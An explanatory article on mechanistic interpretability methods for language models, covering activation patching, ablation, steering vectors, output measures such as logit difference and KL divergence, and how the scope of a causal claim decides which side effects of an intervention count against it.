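# Judging interventions inside neural networks by their intended effect and their side effects

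## Changing a network's internal state and measuring what follows

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of machine-learning research that tries to explain how a neural network computes its output. Researchers study the network's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing an input. Inspecting activations can reveal that information about a city, for instance, is present at some point in the network, but not whether the network uses that information. To find out, researchers intervene by changing some activations partway through the computation, then compare the output with that of an undisturbed run.

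An intervention often changes more than the researcher intended. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark built around cases like the following. A language model completes "Paris is in the continent of" with "Europe". A researcher who thinks she has found where the network holds a city's continent replaces the activations there with those from a sentence about Tokyo, and the model answers "Asia". She then makes the same replacement while the model completes "People in Paris speak", and the model answers "Japanese". The first result alone suggests that this part of the network holds continents, but the two together could also mean that she overwrote nearly everything the model had computed about Paris. *SAEBench* (2025), a later benchmark that includes the same kind of test, gives an example of a clean success, in which the model places Paris in Japan but still gives its language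 as French.

### Inside a transformer

The language models in these experiments are transformers. A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which splits "Colosseum" into four tokens. Each token becomes a vector, a list of numbers (4,096 in Llama 2 7B), which then passes through a stack of layers.

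Every layer contains an attention block and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block. The attention block consists of several attention heads. Each head assigns weights to the current token position and the earlier ones, gathers information from them in proportion to those weights, and passes the result to the current position. The MLP block works on one position at a time. It multiplies that position's vector by a matrix of learned weights, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix. The outputs of the nonlinear function are the activations of the block's neurons.

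Neither block overwrites the vector it receives. Each adds its output to it:

$$x \leftarrow x + \text{Attention}(x), \qquad x \leftarrow x + \text{MLP}(x)$$

The running total at a token position is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts this total into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-Based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) shows that the logits are therefore a sum of contributions from the individual heads, the MLP blocks and the original token vector.

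The site of an intervention is the layer, token position, head, neuron, or direction in activation space where it acts. The choice of site matters because contributions add up in the residual stream. A single head's output is one contribution, while the residual stream at layer 20 is the sum of everything that twenty layers have added at a token position, so replacing it replaces all of those contributions at once.

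### Activation patching

Activation patching replaces the activations at a site in one run with those from another run. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) illustrates it with two prompts, "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in".

1. Run the model on the Eiffel Tower prompt and save its activations. This is the source run, and the model answers "Paris".
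2. Run the model on the Colosseum prompt. This is the base run, and the model answers "Rome".
3. Run the Colosseum prompt again, but at the chosen site insert the activations from the source run. The model computes everything downstream of the site afresh.
4. Compare the output with that of the base run. If it has moved towards "Paris", the site carries information that separates the two prompts, and later layers use it.

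Lincroft and colleagues, who built a browser tool for such experiments, demonstrate one on a nearly identical pair of prompts. They took the layer-20 state at the token "Tower" and inserted it at the same layer of the Colosseum run, which changed the answer from "Rome" to "Paris". When they applied the model's final scoring step directly to that state, "France" ranked first and "Paris" third. The word a state most resembles can therefore differ from the answer it makes the model give, which is one reason to intervene.

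The choice of prompt pair determines what the experiment can detect. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, list alternatives to the source prompt above. Patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence locates where the model represents the language of the text. Patching from "The Louvre is in" locates where it represents the landmark and recalls its city. Patching between "is in the city of" and "is in the country of" locates where it selects which fact to recall. The experiment can't detect features that the two prompts share, and a patch that replaces a whole vector can transfer every difference between them at that site. For Paris and Tokyo, these differences include continent, country, language and time zone.

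Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) note in *MIB* that many researchers also count zeroing, added noise and steering as activation patching. The narrower kind, which uses values from a real run on another input, is also called interchange intervention. Its advantage is that each component only takes values it would have for some actual input.

Raw changes in output are hard to compare across prompts, so researchers usually rescale them. For any measure *m* of the output,

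$$\text{normalised effect} = \frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{base}}}{m_{\text{source}} - m_{\text{base}}}$$

A value of 0 means that the patch left *m* where it was in the base run, and 1 means that the patch moved it all the way to its value in the source run. With invented logits for the two landmarks, and with the "Paris" logit minus the "Rome" logit as *m*, the calculation goes like this:

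| Run | "Paris" logit | "Rome" logit | Difference | Normalised effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base (Colosseum) | 10 | 14 | −4 | 0 |
| Source (Eiffel Tower) | 15 | 11 | +4 | 1 |
| Patched | 14 | 12 | +2 | (2 + 4) / (4 + 4) = 0.75 |

In practice, values can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. In *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) patched models at the line break after an option in multiple-choice questions. They compared two patches, one replacing the whole vector and the other replacing only its component along a single direction, which they had found by training a classifier to recognise correct options. In one condition on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, where they matched options by letter, the whole vector scored 0.178 and the single direction 0.747, so a broader patch does not always have the larger effect. They suggest that the whole vector clashed with the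 text around it. When they matched options by content instead, the whole vector scored 0.702 and the single direction −0.281, meaning that the single-direction patch pushed the output the wrong way. In another experiment, at the last token before the answer, some patches scored above 1 because the patched model favoured the answer more strongly than the source run had.

### Restoring a behaviour and breaking it

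Patching can run in two directions between a clean prompt, which produces the behaviour of interest, and a corrupted prompt, which has been altered so that it does not. Denoising inserts activations from the clean run into the corrupted run to find sites where this restores the behaviour. It tests whether the clean activations at a site are sufficient for the behaviour. Noising inserts corrupted activations into the clean run to find sites where this breaks the behaviour, which tests whether the original activations were necessary.

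Heimersheim and Nanda stress that restoring components and breaking them are not symmetric. If a behaviour needs both component A and component B, breaking either one destroys the behaviour, but restoring A alone does nothing because B is still corrupted. If either A or B is enough, restoring one brings the behaviour back, but breaking one has no effect because the other still produces it. Real transformers contain both arrangements, as some heads depend on earlier heads and some act as backups when another head fails.

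A late site can also pass the test of sufficiency when earlier components do most of the computing. They illustrate this with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron combines the two words and raises the logit of "Prize". Restoring the neuron alone brings back "Prize" even though the head remains corrupted, because the neuron's clean value already reflects what the head copied.

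### Ablations, subspace patches and steering vectors

Ablation removes a site's contribution. Zero ablation sets the activations to zero. Mean ablation sets them to their average over a dataset, which Heimersheim and Nanda consider slightly more principled, since zero has no special meaning for most activations. Resample ablation uses the value from a different input, so it amounts to patching in the breaking direction. Zero ablation in particular can produce off-distribution activations, meaning ones that do not occur on ordinary inputs. *reward-lens* (2026), which describes a software library for models that score answers, warns users to keep this in mind when reading zero-ablation results.

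Subspace patching replaces only part of a vector. In the simplest case the part is the component along one direction, a vector *u* of length one. If *h* stands for the activations at the site, then

$$h_{\text{patched}} = h_{\text{base}} - (h_{\text{base}} \cdot u)\,u + (h_{\text{source}} \cdot u)\,u$$

The first two terms remove the base run's component along *u*, and the third adds the source run's component. Everything perpendicular to *u* stays the same. If a model represented continents along one direction and languages along a perpendicular one, a patch along the first would change the continent component of Paris's vector from Europe to Asia at that site and leave the language component unchanged.

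A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to activations, at a chosen strength, to shift behaviour. They often compute it as the difference between average activations on two contrasting sets of prompts. *PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues, 2026) reviews work in which weakening a direction tied to refusal makes a model refuse fewer harmful requests, while strengthening it can make the model refuse harmless ones too. Unlike a patch, a steering vector does not set activations to the values from a particular run.

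### Measures of change

The simplest measure is accuracy, the share of prompts on which the model's top answer is right. It is easy to interpret, but it misses any change that leaves the top answer the same. When several components contribute to an answer, one can appear more important than the others only because its contribution happened to change the top answer.

Probability is a finer measure, but it responds unevenly to changes in the logits. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that adding 2 to a token's logit can raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. Many researchers use the log-probability, the logarithm of the right answer's probability, which changes by the same amount whenever the probability is multiplied by the same factor. However, it changes little once the probability is close to 1.

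The logit difference is the logit of one answer minus the logit of another, as in the "Difference" column of the table. It suits transformers well because components add to the residual stream, and each addition shifts the difference by a roughly fixed amount. It also cancels anything that raises both logits equally, such as a component that raises the logits of city names in general. Heimersheim and Nanda trust it most among the common measures, but their one serious reservation is that it can improve because the wrong answer's logit fell, rather than because the right answer's logit rose.

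Using the invented numbers above, suppose a patch damages the output so badly that all 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary have the same logit. The difference between "Paris" and "Rome" is now 0, halfway between −4 and +4, so the normalised effect is 0.5. But the patch contained no information about Paris, and it made "Paris" far less likely. If "Rome" had a probability of 90% in the base run, the probability of "Paris" fell from about 1.6% to 0.002%. The log-probability of "Paris" would have revealed this drop, and Heimersheim and Nanda recommend checking individual answers and computing several measures for this reason.

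KL divergence compares whole distributions of output probabilities. For an original distribution *P* and an altered distribution *Q*,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_i P_i \log \frac{P_i}{Q_i}$$

where the sum runs over every token in the vocabulary. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they separate. Take a run that gives "Rome" 90%, "Paris" 2% and all other tokens 8%. A patch halves the first two and spreads the remaining probability over the other tokens in their old proportions. The logit difference between "Paris" and "Rome" does not move at all, while the KL divergence is about 0.48 (with natural logarithms). The price of this breadth, as Heimersheim and Nanda observe, is that the measure also picks up variation that nobody cares about. Nor does it distinguish a change for the better from a change for the worse.

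The reference distribution depends on the purpose. Zhang and Nanda measure distance from the clean run to see how much of its behaviour a patch restores. The natural reference for finding out what else an intervention disturbed is the same model's output distribution on the same text without the intervention.

### Target effects and side effects

The target effect of an intervention is the change it makes in the behaviour the claim is about. A side effect is any change outside that behaviour, whether harmful or not. Off-target damage is a side effect that makes other behaviour worse. Side effects can also be improvements. For example, Heimersheim and Nanda mention attention heads that consistently lower performance on a task, and an intervention that disabled such a head while aiming at something else would improve performance on that task.

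Canesse and colleagues measured both the target effect and the off-target damage of steering methods meant to make a model refuse harmful requests that it had previously answered. On Gemma 3 4B, a method that adds a refusal direction on every prompt had the intended effect, raising the refusal rate on such requests and close variants of them from 18.2% to 87.1%. But in the same test, the share of harmless prompts with similar wording or structure that the model did not refuse fell from 98.8% to 28.4%. A second method, which adjusts the strength of steering to signs of harmfulness in the prompt, reached a similar refusal rate of 87.6% on the harmful requests, and the model still did not refuse 86.7% of the harmless prompts. Measuring only the target effect would have missed this difference in off-target damage.

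In the Paris example, "Asia" is the target effect. "Japanese" is a side effect, and also damage, because the model got the language right before the patch. How heavily this counts against the researcher depends on how much she claimed about the site.

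## How the scope of a claim decides which side effects count against it

In the Paris example, the answer "Japanese" is consistent with the researcher claiming only that the site matters when the model names a city's continent, but it refutes the claim that the site holds the continent and nothing else. These claims differ in scope, which has four parts: the object (a layer, a head, a direction), the role the claim gives it, the inputs the claim covers, and how exclusively the claim ties the object to the behaviour.

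### Six claims from one patching result

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, distinguish a site's causal relevance from its causal role. If patching or ablating a site changes a behaviour, the site is relevant to that behaviour, but several accounts of what the site does may fit the same change. To choose between them, researchers have to state the operation they think the site performs, then work out which downstream quantities an intervention should change and which it should leave roughly unchanged.

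Their example comes from birdsong. When experimenters suddenly silence one song region of a zebra finch's brain, its singing suffers at once, but if they destroy the region permanently, the singing suffers and then recovers. Hu and colleagues attribute the difference to the suddenness of the silencing, which also disrupts circuits downstream. The silencing experiment therefore shows that the region is relevant to singing, but not what it does.

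The table below lists six claims that researchers might make from one patching result, where S is the site and B is the behaviour that changed.

| Claim | Side effects it predicts | Side effects it permits | Side effects it forbids |
|---|---|---|---|
| S matters for B | None | Any | None |
| Information that B needs passes through S | Changes in other behaviours that take the same information from S | Changes in behaviours that use anything else at S | None |
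| S encodes variable V separately from variable W | Changes in other behaviours that use V | Changes in behaviours that use W, if the patch replaces all of S | Changes in behaviours that use W, if the patch replaces only the part that encodes V |
| S performs an operation that many tasks use | Damage to the other tasks that use the operation | Damage to tasks that do not use it, since S may have further roles | None |
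| S serves B only | None | Disruption no greater than a comparable intervention elsewhere would cause | Any further change outside B |
| S is the whole mechanism of B | None | Damage to other behaviours that share the mechanism | None |

Four of the six claims rule out no side effects, so wide damage alone cannot refute them. One of these is the claim to have found the whole mechanism, because a site S can be the whole mechanism of a behaviour B and also serve other behaviours. The tests of this claim are whether B disappears when S is removed and whether S is enough to produce B. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that a successful patch shows neither that B needs S nor that S is the only mechanism, since other routes through the network may work equally well.

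A circuit is a small set of components that researchers hold responsible for a behaviour. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) tested whether circuits serve one task only. They extracted circuits for six tasks, including addition and science questions, in five language models, then zeroed each circuit and measured accuracy on every task. If a circuit served only its own task, removing it should hurt that task far more than removing another task's circuit would. For circuits made of attention heads and whole MLP blocks, the average difference was 0.7 percentage points with one method of finding circuits and 5.4 with another. For circuits made of individual neurons, it was 29.4 and 26.8 points.

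The damage is therefore evidence against the claim that each of these circuits of heads and blocks serves only one task, but not against the claim that they perform operations that many tasks use. Li and Subramani suggest that such reuse may even help models generalise. However, shared damage does not show that the tasks share an operation. In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuits for all six tasks had 17 components in common, and 14 of these were MLP blocks, which the model may need for any task.

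*Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) reports that an attention head used by several tasks often produces a distinct output for each, so two tasks may depend on the same head for different things. In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026), heads selected on a symbolic task also affected answers on a task in ordinary language. Both tasks required yes-or-no answers, however, so the heads might have helped to weigh evidence or merely to process that kind of answer. To support a claim about a shared operation, the tasks need to have that operation in common and as little else as possible.

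### Predicted side effects as evidence: induction heads

Induction heads are attention heads that copy earlier text. When a token *a* that was earlier followed by *b* appears again, an induction head attends to the earlier *b* and promotes it as the next token (*Copy-Paste Language Models*, 2026). For instance, if a text has mentioned "Marie Curie", the head raises the probability of "Curie" after a second "Marie".

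Suppose a researcher studying how a model repeats surnames in news stories finds an attention head and ablates it. The model gets fewer surnames right and also becomes worse at repeating product codes and random strings of tokens. This extra damage would count against a claim that the head serves only surnames. But she should expect it if she claimed that the head copies whatever followed the current token the last time it appeared, because the head should then matter wherever a task needs such copying. She would have reason to doubt this broader claim if the model still repeated product codes as well as before.

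Bayes' theorem makes the point precise. For a claim *H* and a side effect *E*,

$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(E \mid H)\,P(H) + P(E \mid \neg H)\,P(\neg H)}$$

If a result is more probable when a hypothesis is true than when it is false, finding the result raises the probability of the hypothesis, and looking for it without finding it lowers that probability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the researcher starts with 50% confidence in the copying claim and thinks damage to product codes is 90% likely if the claim is true and 30% likely if it is false. Finding the damage raises her confidence to 75%, and not finding it lowers it to 12.5%. But if her ablation is so crude that damage to product codes is 85% likely even if the claim is false, finding the damage raises her confidence only to 51%. Permitted side effects are almost no evidence for the same reason, since they are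 about equally likely whether the claim is true or false.

Experiments on induction heads have confirmed the main prediction, though not in every case. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), ablating all induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance at predicting artificial token sequences. A model with 3 billion parameters also did much worse but stayed above chance. Ablating the same number of other heads, chosen at random, had a small or negligible effect.

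*Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports more mixed results from ablating one head at a time. Its experiments zeroed the strongest induction head in each of several small models and compared the effect on a copying test with the effect of ablating 24 random heads. The induction head's effect stood out clearly in OPT-125M and Pythia-160M but was weak or not significant in the GPT-2 family.

The weak results count more against the claim that one head is indispensable for copying than against the claim that the head copies, because other heads may act as backups. *Copy-Paste Language Models* found 13 to 15 induction heads in ordinary models on sequences of 128 tokens. Researchers can check for backups by ablating the heads together.

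*Reading Without a Reader* also shows how a side result can narrow a claim. Ablating the MLP block in the induction head's layer damaged copying about as much as ablating the head, or more. In Pythia-70M, the copying score fell by 2.16 without the block and by 1.41 without the head. The paper therefore claims only that induction circuits play a causal role in in-context learning (using earlier text in a prompt to predict what comes later), not that attention matters more than the MLP. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), an early source of the copying account, limited its conclusion similarly. It called induction heads the primary mechanism of in-context learning in small models without MLP blocks, but described its evidence for models with MLP blocks as only suggestive.

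The meaning of "in-context learning" also matters. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) notes that the earlier work measured how prediction improves as a text goes on, whereas its own experiments measured accuracy on tasks with a few worked examples in the prompt. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) compares induction heads with function-vector heads, which carry a compact representation of the task that the examples demonstrate. In all three models tested, ablating induction heads did more to reduce how much earlier text helped prediction, and ablating function-vector heads did more to reduce accuracy on tasks with examples. The claim that induction heads are the main mechanism of in-context learning is therefore better supported when the term refers to improvement in prediction over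 a text than when it refers to accuracy on tasks with examples.

A more specific account of copying also changes which side effects to expect. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd et al., 2025) distinguishes token heads, which copy single tokens, from concept heads, which copy whole words as units of meaning. Token heads are vital for repeating nonsense, while concept heads are responsible for tasks such as translating a word. Ablating the token heads made models paraphrase text that they would otherwise have copied word for word. The general claim that a head copies earlier text does not predict this paraphrasing, but the claim that it copies individual tokens does, provided that another route can still carry the meaning.

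### Damage under the intervention that the claim is about

Damage from an intervention counts against a claim only if the claim predicts that the intervention won't cause it. A claim that a model stores a city's country in one subspace predicts that patching this subspace won't change the model's answer about the city's language. It doesn't predict the same for patching the whole layer, which also replaces the layer's information about the language, however the model stores it. Philosophers of causation call an intervention that changes more than the variable under test "fat-handed".

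The same rule limits what a failed test can show. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) studies whether a model's explanation of an answer draws on the cue that caused the answer. It treats a failed control as showing that an effect is "not established" for one intervention, at one site and strength, on one output measure. A different subspace, or components outside the tested set, might still carry the influence. A damaging result from a subspace patch therefore counts directly against the claim about that subspace but only weakly against the claim that the variable has some separate place in the layer.

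Even a perfectly precise patch can have side effects. Suppose a model stores country and language separately at layer 15, but later layers use the country to work out the language. Changing only the country at layer 15 would then change both answers, and the claim of separate storage could still be true. Before counting such a change against the claim, researchers need some reason to think that the model does not compute one variable from the other.

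The side effects that count against a claim also depend on the inputs it covers. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) describes a patching score as an average over a population of intervention tests. A researcher who has tested only short English sentences about capital cities can limit her claim to them, and damage on Hindi prompts about villages would then not refute it. But she also can't use the score to predict what would happen on the Hindi prompts.

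### A constructed example

The following experiment and its numbers are invented. A researcher pairs cities that differ in country, language and continent. Each prompt contains a city's name, followed by either a question about its country, language or continent or an unrelated sum. She replaces the full residual-stream state at the city's name in a middle layer with the state from a run on the other city in the pair. The model's answer switches to the other city's country in 90% of cases, its language in 85% and its continent in 80%. Its answers to the sums do not change.

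She first claims that information about the city passes through this site. The result supports this claim, because a patch that merely disrupted the model would seldom produce the other city's country and would probably have caused errors in some of the sums.

Next she claims that the state carries the city's identity. The result, including the side effects, supports this too. If later layers use the state to identify the city in the prompt, then changing it should change every fact the model looks up about the city. The claim would have looked doubtful if only the country had changed.

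The support is not conclusive. A state that carried only the country might give the same pattern, since later layers could derive "Japanese" and "Asia" from "Japan". She could test this by swapping two cities in the same country, such as Paris and Lyon, and asking which river runs through the city. The answer should change if the state carries the city's identity, but not if it carries only the country.

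She could also check whether the three answers switch for the same pairs. From the separate rates alone, the share of pairs for which all three switch could lie anywhere between 55% and 80%:

$$0.90 + 0.85 + 0.80 - 2 = 0.55, \qquad \min(0.90,\,0.85,\,0.80) = 0.80$$

If the switches were independent, the share would be about 61%. A share near 80% would suggest a common cause, as we would expect if the patch either transfers the whole city or fails. A lower share would be harder to interpret, because the patch might transfer the new city in every case and the model might still sometimes fail to recall one of its facts.

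Her third claim is that the state stores the country separately from the language. The experiment has not tested this, because she replaced the full state, which would have changed the language whether or not the two are stored separately. To test the claim, she would need to find a direction for the country and patch only that. If the answer about the country then switched while the language stayed the same, that would support the claim.

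Finally, she claims that the whole site serves country recall only. The result refutes this. If the claim were true, no intervention at the site would change the language or the continent, except through general disruption, and general disruption can't explain why the model gave the other city's language in 85% of cases. She could instead claim that some part of the site serves country recall only, but her experiment doesn't test that either.

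### Evidence about a mechanism and costs of control

Someone who wants to use an intervention to control a model has other reasons to care about its side effects. Suppose a publisher wants a model to stop reproducing articles word for word and ablates its token-copying heads. Going by Feucht and colleagues' results, the model should paraphrase more and get worse at repeating order numbers, which it has to copy exactly. This damage would support the claim that the heads copy tokens, but it might also make the intervention useless to the publisher.

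A side effect can count against a claim even if it is harmless or welcome. Suppose that a patch meant to change only a city's continent also corrects a wrong answer about its language. The correction doesn't harm users, but it is evidence against the claim that the patched direction carries only the continent, because that claim rules out a change to the language. The harm from a side effect depends instead on whether the change is for the worse, how often it occurs and how much users lose by it. An engineer can measure this harm without establishing how the intervention works.

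Successful control is likewise weak evidence about mechanism. Joshi and colleagues consider a steering vector that reliably makes a model refuse requests. Researchers can use it to control refusal, but the vector may mix several concepts or work by a route that the model does not normally use. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) makes the same distinction between claims about control, which require fair comparison with other methods, and claims about mechanism, which concern the computation in the unmodified model. A patch can produce the right output by activating a dormant pathway, and it then controls the output but misleads researchers about how the unmodified model computes it.

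Side effects also depend on the form of the intervention. Li and Subramani think their results may bear on model editing, in which engineers change particular weight matrices to alter a stored fact. If many tasks depend on the same matrices, an edit may affect all of those tasks. They consider the results less relevant to safety methods that adjust a direction in activation space, because these methods do not remove or rewrite whole components.

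### How researchers state the scope of their claims

Published papers often use words that suggest a broader claim than the experiment tested. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 papers on model internals. They distinguished three levels of causal question: whether two things go together, whether changing one changes the other, and what would have happened in a particular case under a different intervention. They compared the level each method could reach with the level the wording suggested. For example, they placed "affects" on the second level and "encodes" or "the circuit" on the third.

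A reader could take the wording of 53.5% of the scorable claims as stronger than the evidence. For 12.4%, the gap was two levels, as when a paper trains a classifier on activations and concludes that the model "encodes" a concept. The overall figure falls to 47% without the cases that rest only on the word "the" or on conventional verbs.

"Roughly half" is therefore a fair but imprecise summary. Claude Opus 4.5 made the main annotations under human oversight. When seven language models classified the same claims again with a fixed prompt, the share they marked as too strong ranged from 34% to 66%. The scoring also treated "may encode" like "encodes". Joshi and colleagues stress that they measured how readers could take the sentences, not whether the findings are wrong. Still, the wording affects how readers judge side effects. If they read "the circuit for country recall", they may treat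 a change in language as a refutation, even if the patch was only meant to show that the circuit matters.

In *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) checked ten papers for the assumptions that connect a measured effect to a causal conclusion. For activation patching, for example, one must assume that the patched components account for every causal pathway and that the patch does not activate a parallel circuit. None of the papers had a section devoted to such assumptions. Six discussed them in part, and four did not state them explicitly. Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately and one person coded them, so we can't tell from the counts how common it is to state these assumptions.

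They then gave 30 papers to two coders, who again recorded no dedicated section. But the coders saw only titles, abstracts and basic publication details, so they couldn't tell whether the full papers contained such a section. The second audit is more informative about what papers put in their abstracts. In 19 to 26 of the 30, depending on how disagreements are resolved, the coders found a measure such as the size of an ablation effect used to support a causal claim without a statement of the assumptions behind it. Agreement between the coders was moderate at best.

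Lin and Liu want authors to state in the abstract whether a claim is causal, name the strategy that supports it, and list its assumptions. They also want authors to test at least one assumption or say what finding would count against it, and to explain how the conclusions would change if the assumptions failed. They expect the objection that interpretability is engineering and doesn't need such formality. They reply that the requirement applies only to papers that make causal claims, and that other papers can describe their results without causal language. They also accept that authors might respond with boilerplate, and ask reviewers to distinguish substantive assumptions from perfunctory ones.

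*FlyHack* (Dhawan, 2026) shows how much a conclusion can depend on choices that a short claim leaves out. The study tested flyvis, a neural network with the wiring of the fruit fly's visual system. Its makers released 50 trained versions with the same wiring but different learned parameters. Dhawan silenced the output of T4 and T5, two groups of cells that respond to motion. In 40 versions, the network then reproduced its normal response on at most two of eight test clips, but in two versions it still did so on six. Even a large effect did not show that the rest of the circuit needed these cells, since silencing them also removed eight of the 34 cell types that feed the output directly.

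Dhawan also searched for small sets of cell types that would preserve the direction preferences of T4 and T5. The search succeeded in 25 versions of the model and failed in the other 25. A researcher who studied only one version could have reached either conclusion and stated it as a fact about the model.

The choice of intervention mattered as much. In ten of the versions, Dhawan looked for small sets of connections that could reproduce the behaviour with the rest disabled. When he set the rest to zero, a step-by-step search of up to 60 connections found no adequate set in any version. When he replaced them with their average current on the same clip, the search succeeded in 16 of 20 cases, typically with four or five connections. But only three of those sets contained a path from the light-sensing cells to the output. The average currents had leaked information about the clip into the rest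 of the network, so the apparently compact circuits were artefacts of the replacement. Dhawan concludes that claims about circuits should name the model family, the intervention, the way of dividing up the circuit and the trained version. He tested one architecture, but the same questions arise for any claim based on one model and one kind of ablation.

### Setting the scope before the experiment

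If scope decides what counts as damage, a researcher might protect any claim by adjusting its scope afterwards to fit the results. The researcher with the city data could first claim that the site serves only country recall. After seeing the language change, she could say that she had meant city identity all along and present the same damage as support. If the sums had changed too, she could have claimed that the site serves factual recall in general.

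The remedy is to write down the scope and the forbidden side effects before the analysis. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) argues that a claim which misses a numerical threshold set in advance "cannot be silently re-scoped to a weaker form". For the claim about separate storage, researchers might record a direction at layer 15, a list of cities and question templates, and a patch along that direction. They might then require the country to switch in at least 70% of cases, reject the claim if the language switches in more than 5% of cases, and not count damage from patching the whole layer against the claim.

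Some recent studies set their predictions in advance and report which ones failed. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026), a study of which rules survive a model's training, placed its predictions and thresholds under version control before the relevant data existed or before anyone had read them. It lists which predictions passed, which failed and which could not be scored because of its own validity checks. Dhawan predicted that at least 35 of the 50 fly models would respond as real flies do to a stationary pattern of light and dark in both orientations. Three did so in each orientation but none did in both, and he reports the failure. He set his predictions before the analyses, but no outside registry recorded the date, so readers have to take his word for it. Preregistered tests would let readers check the date.

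The site of an intervention should also be chosen without using the intervention's results. Eftekharizadeh warns against picking the layer where an intervention works and then reporting that it works there. He chose sites by a separate criterion, on separate data, before looking at any intervention outcome, and analysed each final test set once. When one model passed his test with interventions of unequal size, he reported both the pass and the imbalance rather than change the criterion.

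Researchers can still revise a claim after a surprise. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) revises an earlier account of the heads that lead a model to reuse material from its prompt. The earlier account treated these heads as specific to a task. The revision is based on new experiments, in which searches on different relations repeatedly found a component whose effect carried over from one relation to another, alongside some more specialised structure.

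*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) proposes that an interpretation should predict what happens under conditions researchers have not yet examined. Swapping Paris and Lyon tests the claim about city identity in this way. The researcher can adopt the claim based on the language data, but she then needs the answers about rivers, or similar data, to test it.

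## What a broad patch with a large effect can and cannot show

The broadest patch within a layer replaces its entire state, at every token position, with the state from the source run. If the two prompts have the same number of tokens, this always makes the model's next-token prediction identical to that of the source run, whatever the network is like inside. If $h_\ell(x)$ stands for all the states at layer ℓ on prompt *x*, and $g_\ell$ for everything the remaining layers do, then

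$$\text{output}(x) = g_\ell(h_\ell(x)), \qquad \text{output}_{\text{patched}} = g_\ell(h_\ell(x_{\text{source}})) = \text{output}(x_{\text{source}})$$

The later layers can access the base prompt only through the states that the patch has overwritten, so the normalised effect is exactly 1 at layers 3, 15 and 30. A model would give this result whether it recalled continents at layer 5 or at layer 25, so a researcher can't use it to locate the recall.

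A small patch can have the same defect. A transformer computes its prediction from the last layer's vector at the last token, so replacing that one vector also reproduces the source run's output. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues found strong effects near this point and called them unsurprising.

### Containing the mechanism and locating it

Most broad patches replace less than a whole layer, so they can fail, which makes their success informative. Suppose a researcher replaces the full vector at the token "Paris" in layer 15, and the model then places Paris in Asia. Something in that vector is a mediator, a variable through which the choice of city affects the answer. But the vector has thousands of dimensions, and the result doesn't show which part of it matters.

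Testing more prompts would not help locate the continent within the vector. Suppose one hypothesis places it along a direction *u*, and another places it along a direction *v*. The patch replaces both components, so both hypotheses predict "Asia" with the same probability for every pair of cities. Testing 10,000 pairs would measure the size of the effect precisely but give the researcher no reason to prefer *u* to *v*.

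A large effect from a broad patch also doesn't rule out other regions. The residual stream carries information forward, so the same patch might work equally well at layer 14 or 16. A failed broad patch doesn't rule out the patched region either, because one part of the replacement can interfere with another. In one of Wong and colleagues' experiments, for example, the full vector had a much weaker effect than a single direction within it.

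### Producing a particular answer

A patch can lower accuracy just by damaging the model, but damage rarely produces one particular wrong answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a patch that transfers the city's country makes the model name the source city's country in 90% of cases, while a damaged model picks at random among 50 countries and so names that country in only 2%. A single switch to the source city's country is then 45 times as likely under transfer as under damage, and switches on two independent pairs are 2,025 times as likely. A researcher who recorded only whether the answer was wrong could hardly separate the two explanations, because random picks would also be wrong 98% of the time.

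Real damage is less uniform, and a damaged model may fall back on a common answer such as "United States", so she should use many source cities and check that the answer changes to match the source. The advantage also shrinks when few answers are possible. On a yes-or-no question, a guessing model gives the source run's answer half the time, and the ratio falls from 45 to 1.8. She should also record the probability of the source answer, because the logit difference can rise even when a patch only breaks the model.

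If a patch makes the model give the specified answer, that is good evidence that the patch did more than damage the model in a general way. But the answer doesn't show precisely where in the layer the effect comes from, because patching the whole layer produces the source answer every time.

### Fat-handed interventions

The philosopher James Woodward defines causation through interventions. Roughly, *X* causes *Y* if some possible intervention on *X* would change *Y*. The intervention must change *X*, override the other causes of *X*, affect *Y* only through *X*, and be independent of any cause of *Y* that bypasses *X*. An intervention is fat-handed if it affects *Y* by a route through *X* and also changes "other variables that are not on this route and that affect Y", as Woodward puts it in a passage Krickel quotes in *Saving the Mutual Manipulability Account of Constitutive Relevance*.

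Let *X* be the model's representation of the continent and *Y* its answer about the continent. A patch on the full vector also changes the model's answer about the language. This side effect is a sign that the patch changed some variable other than *X*, but it is not itself a confounder, and the other variable may or may not affect *Y*.

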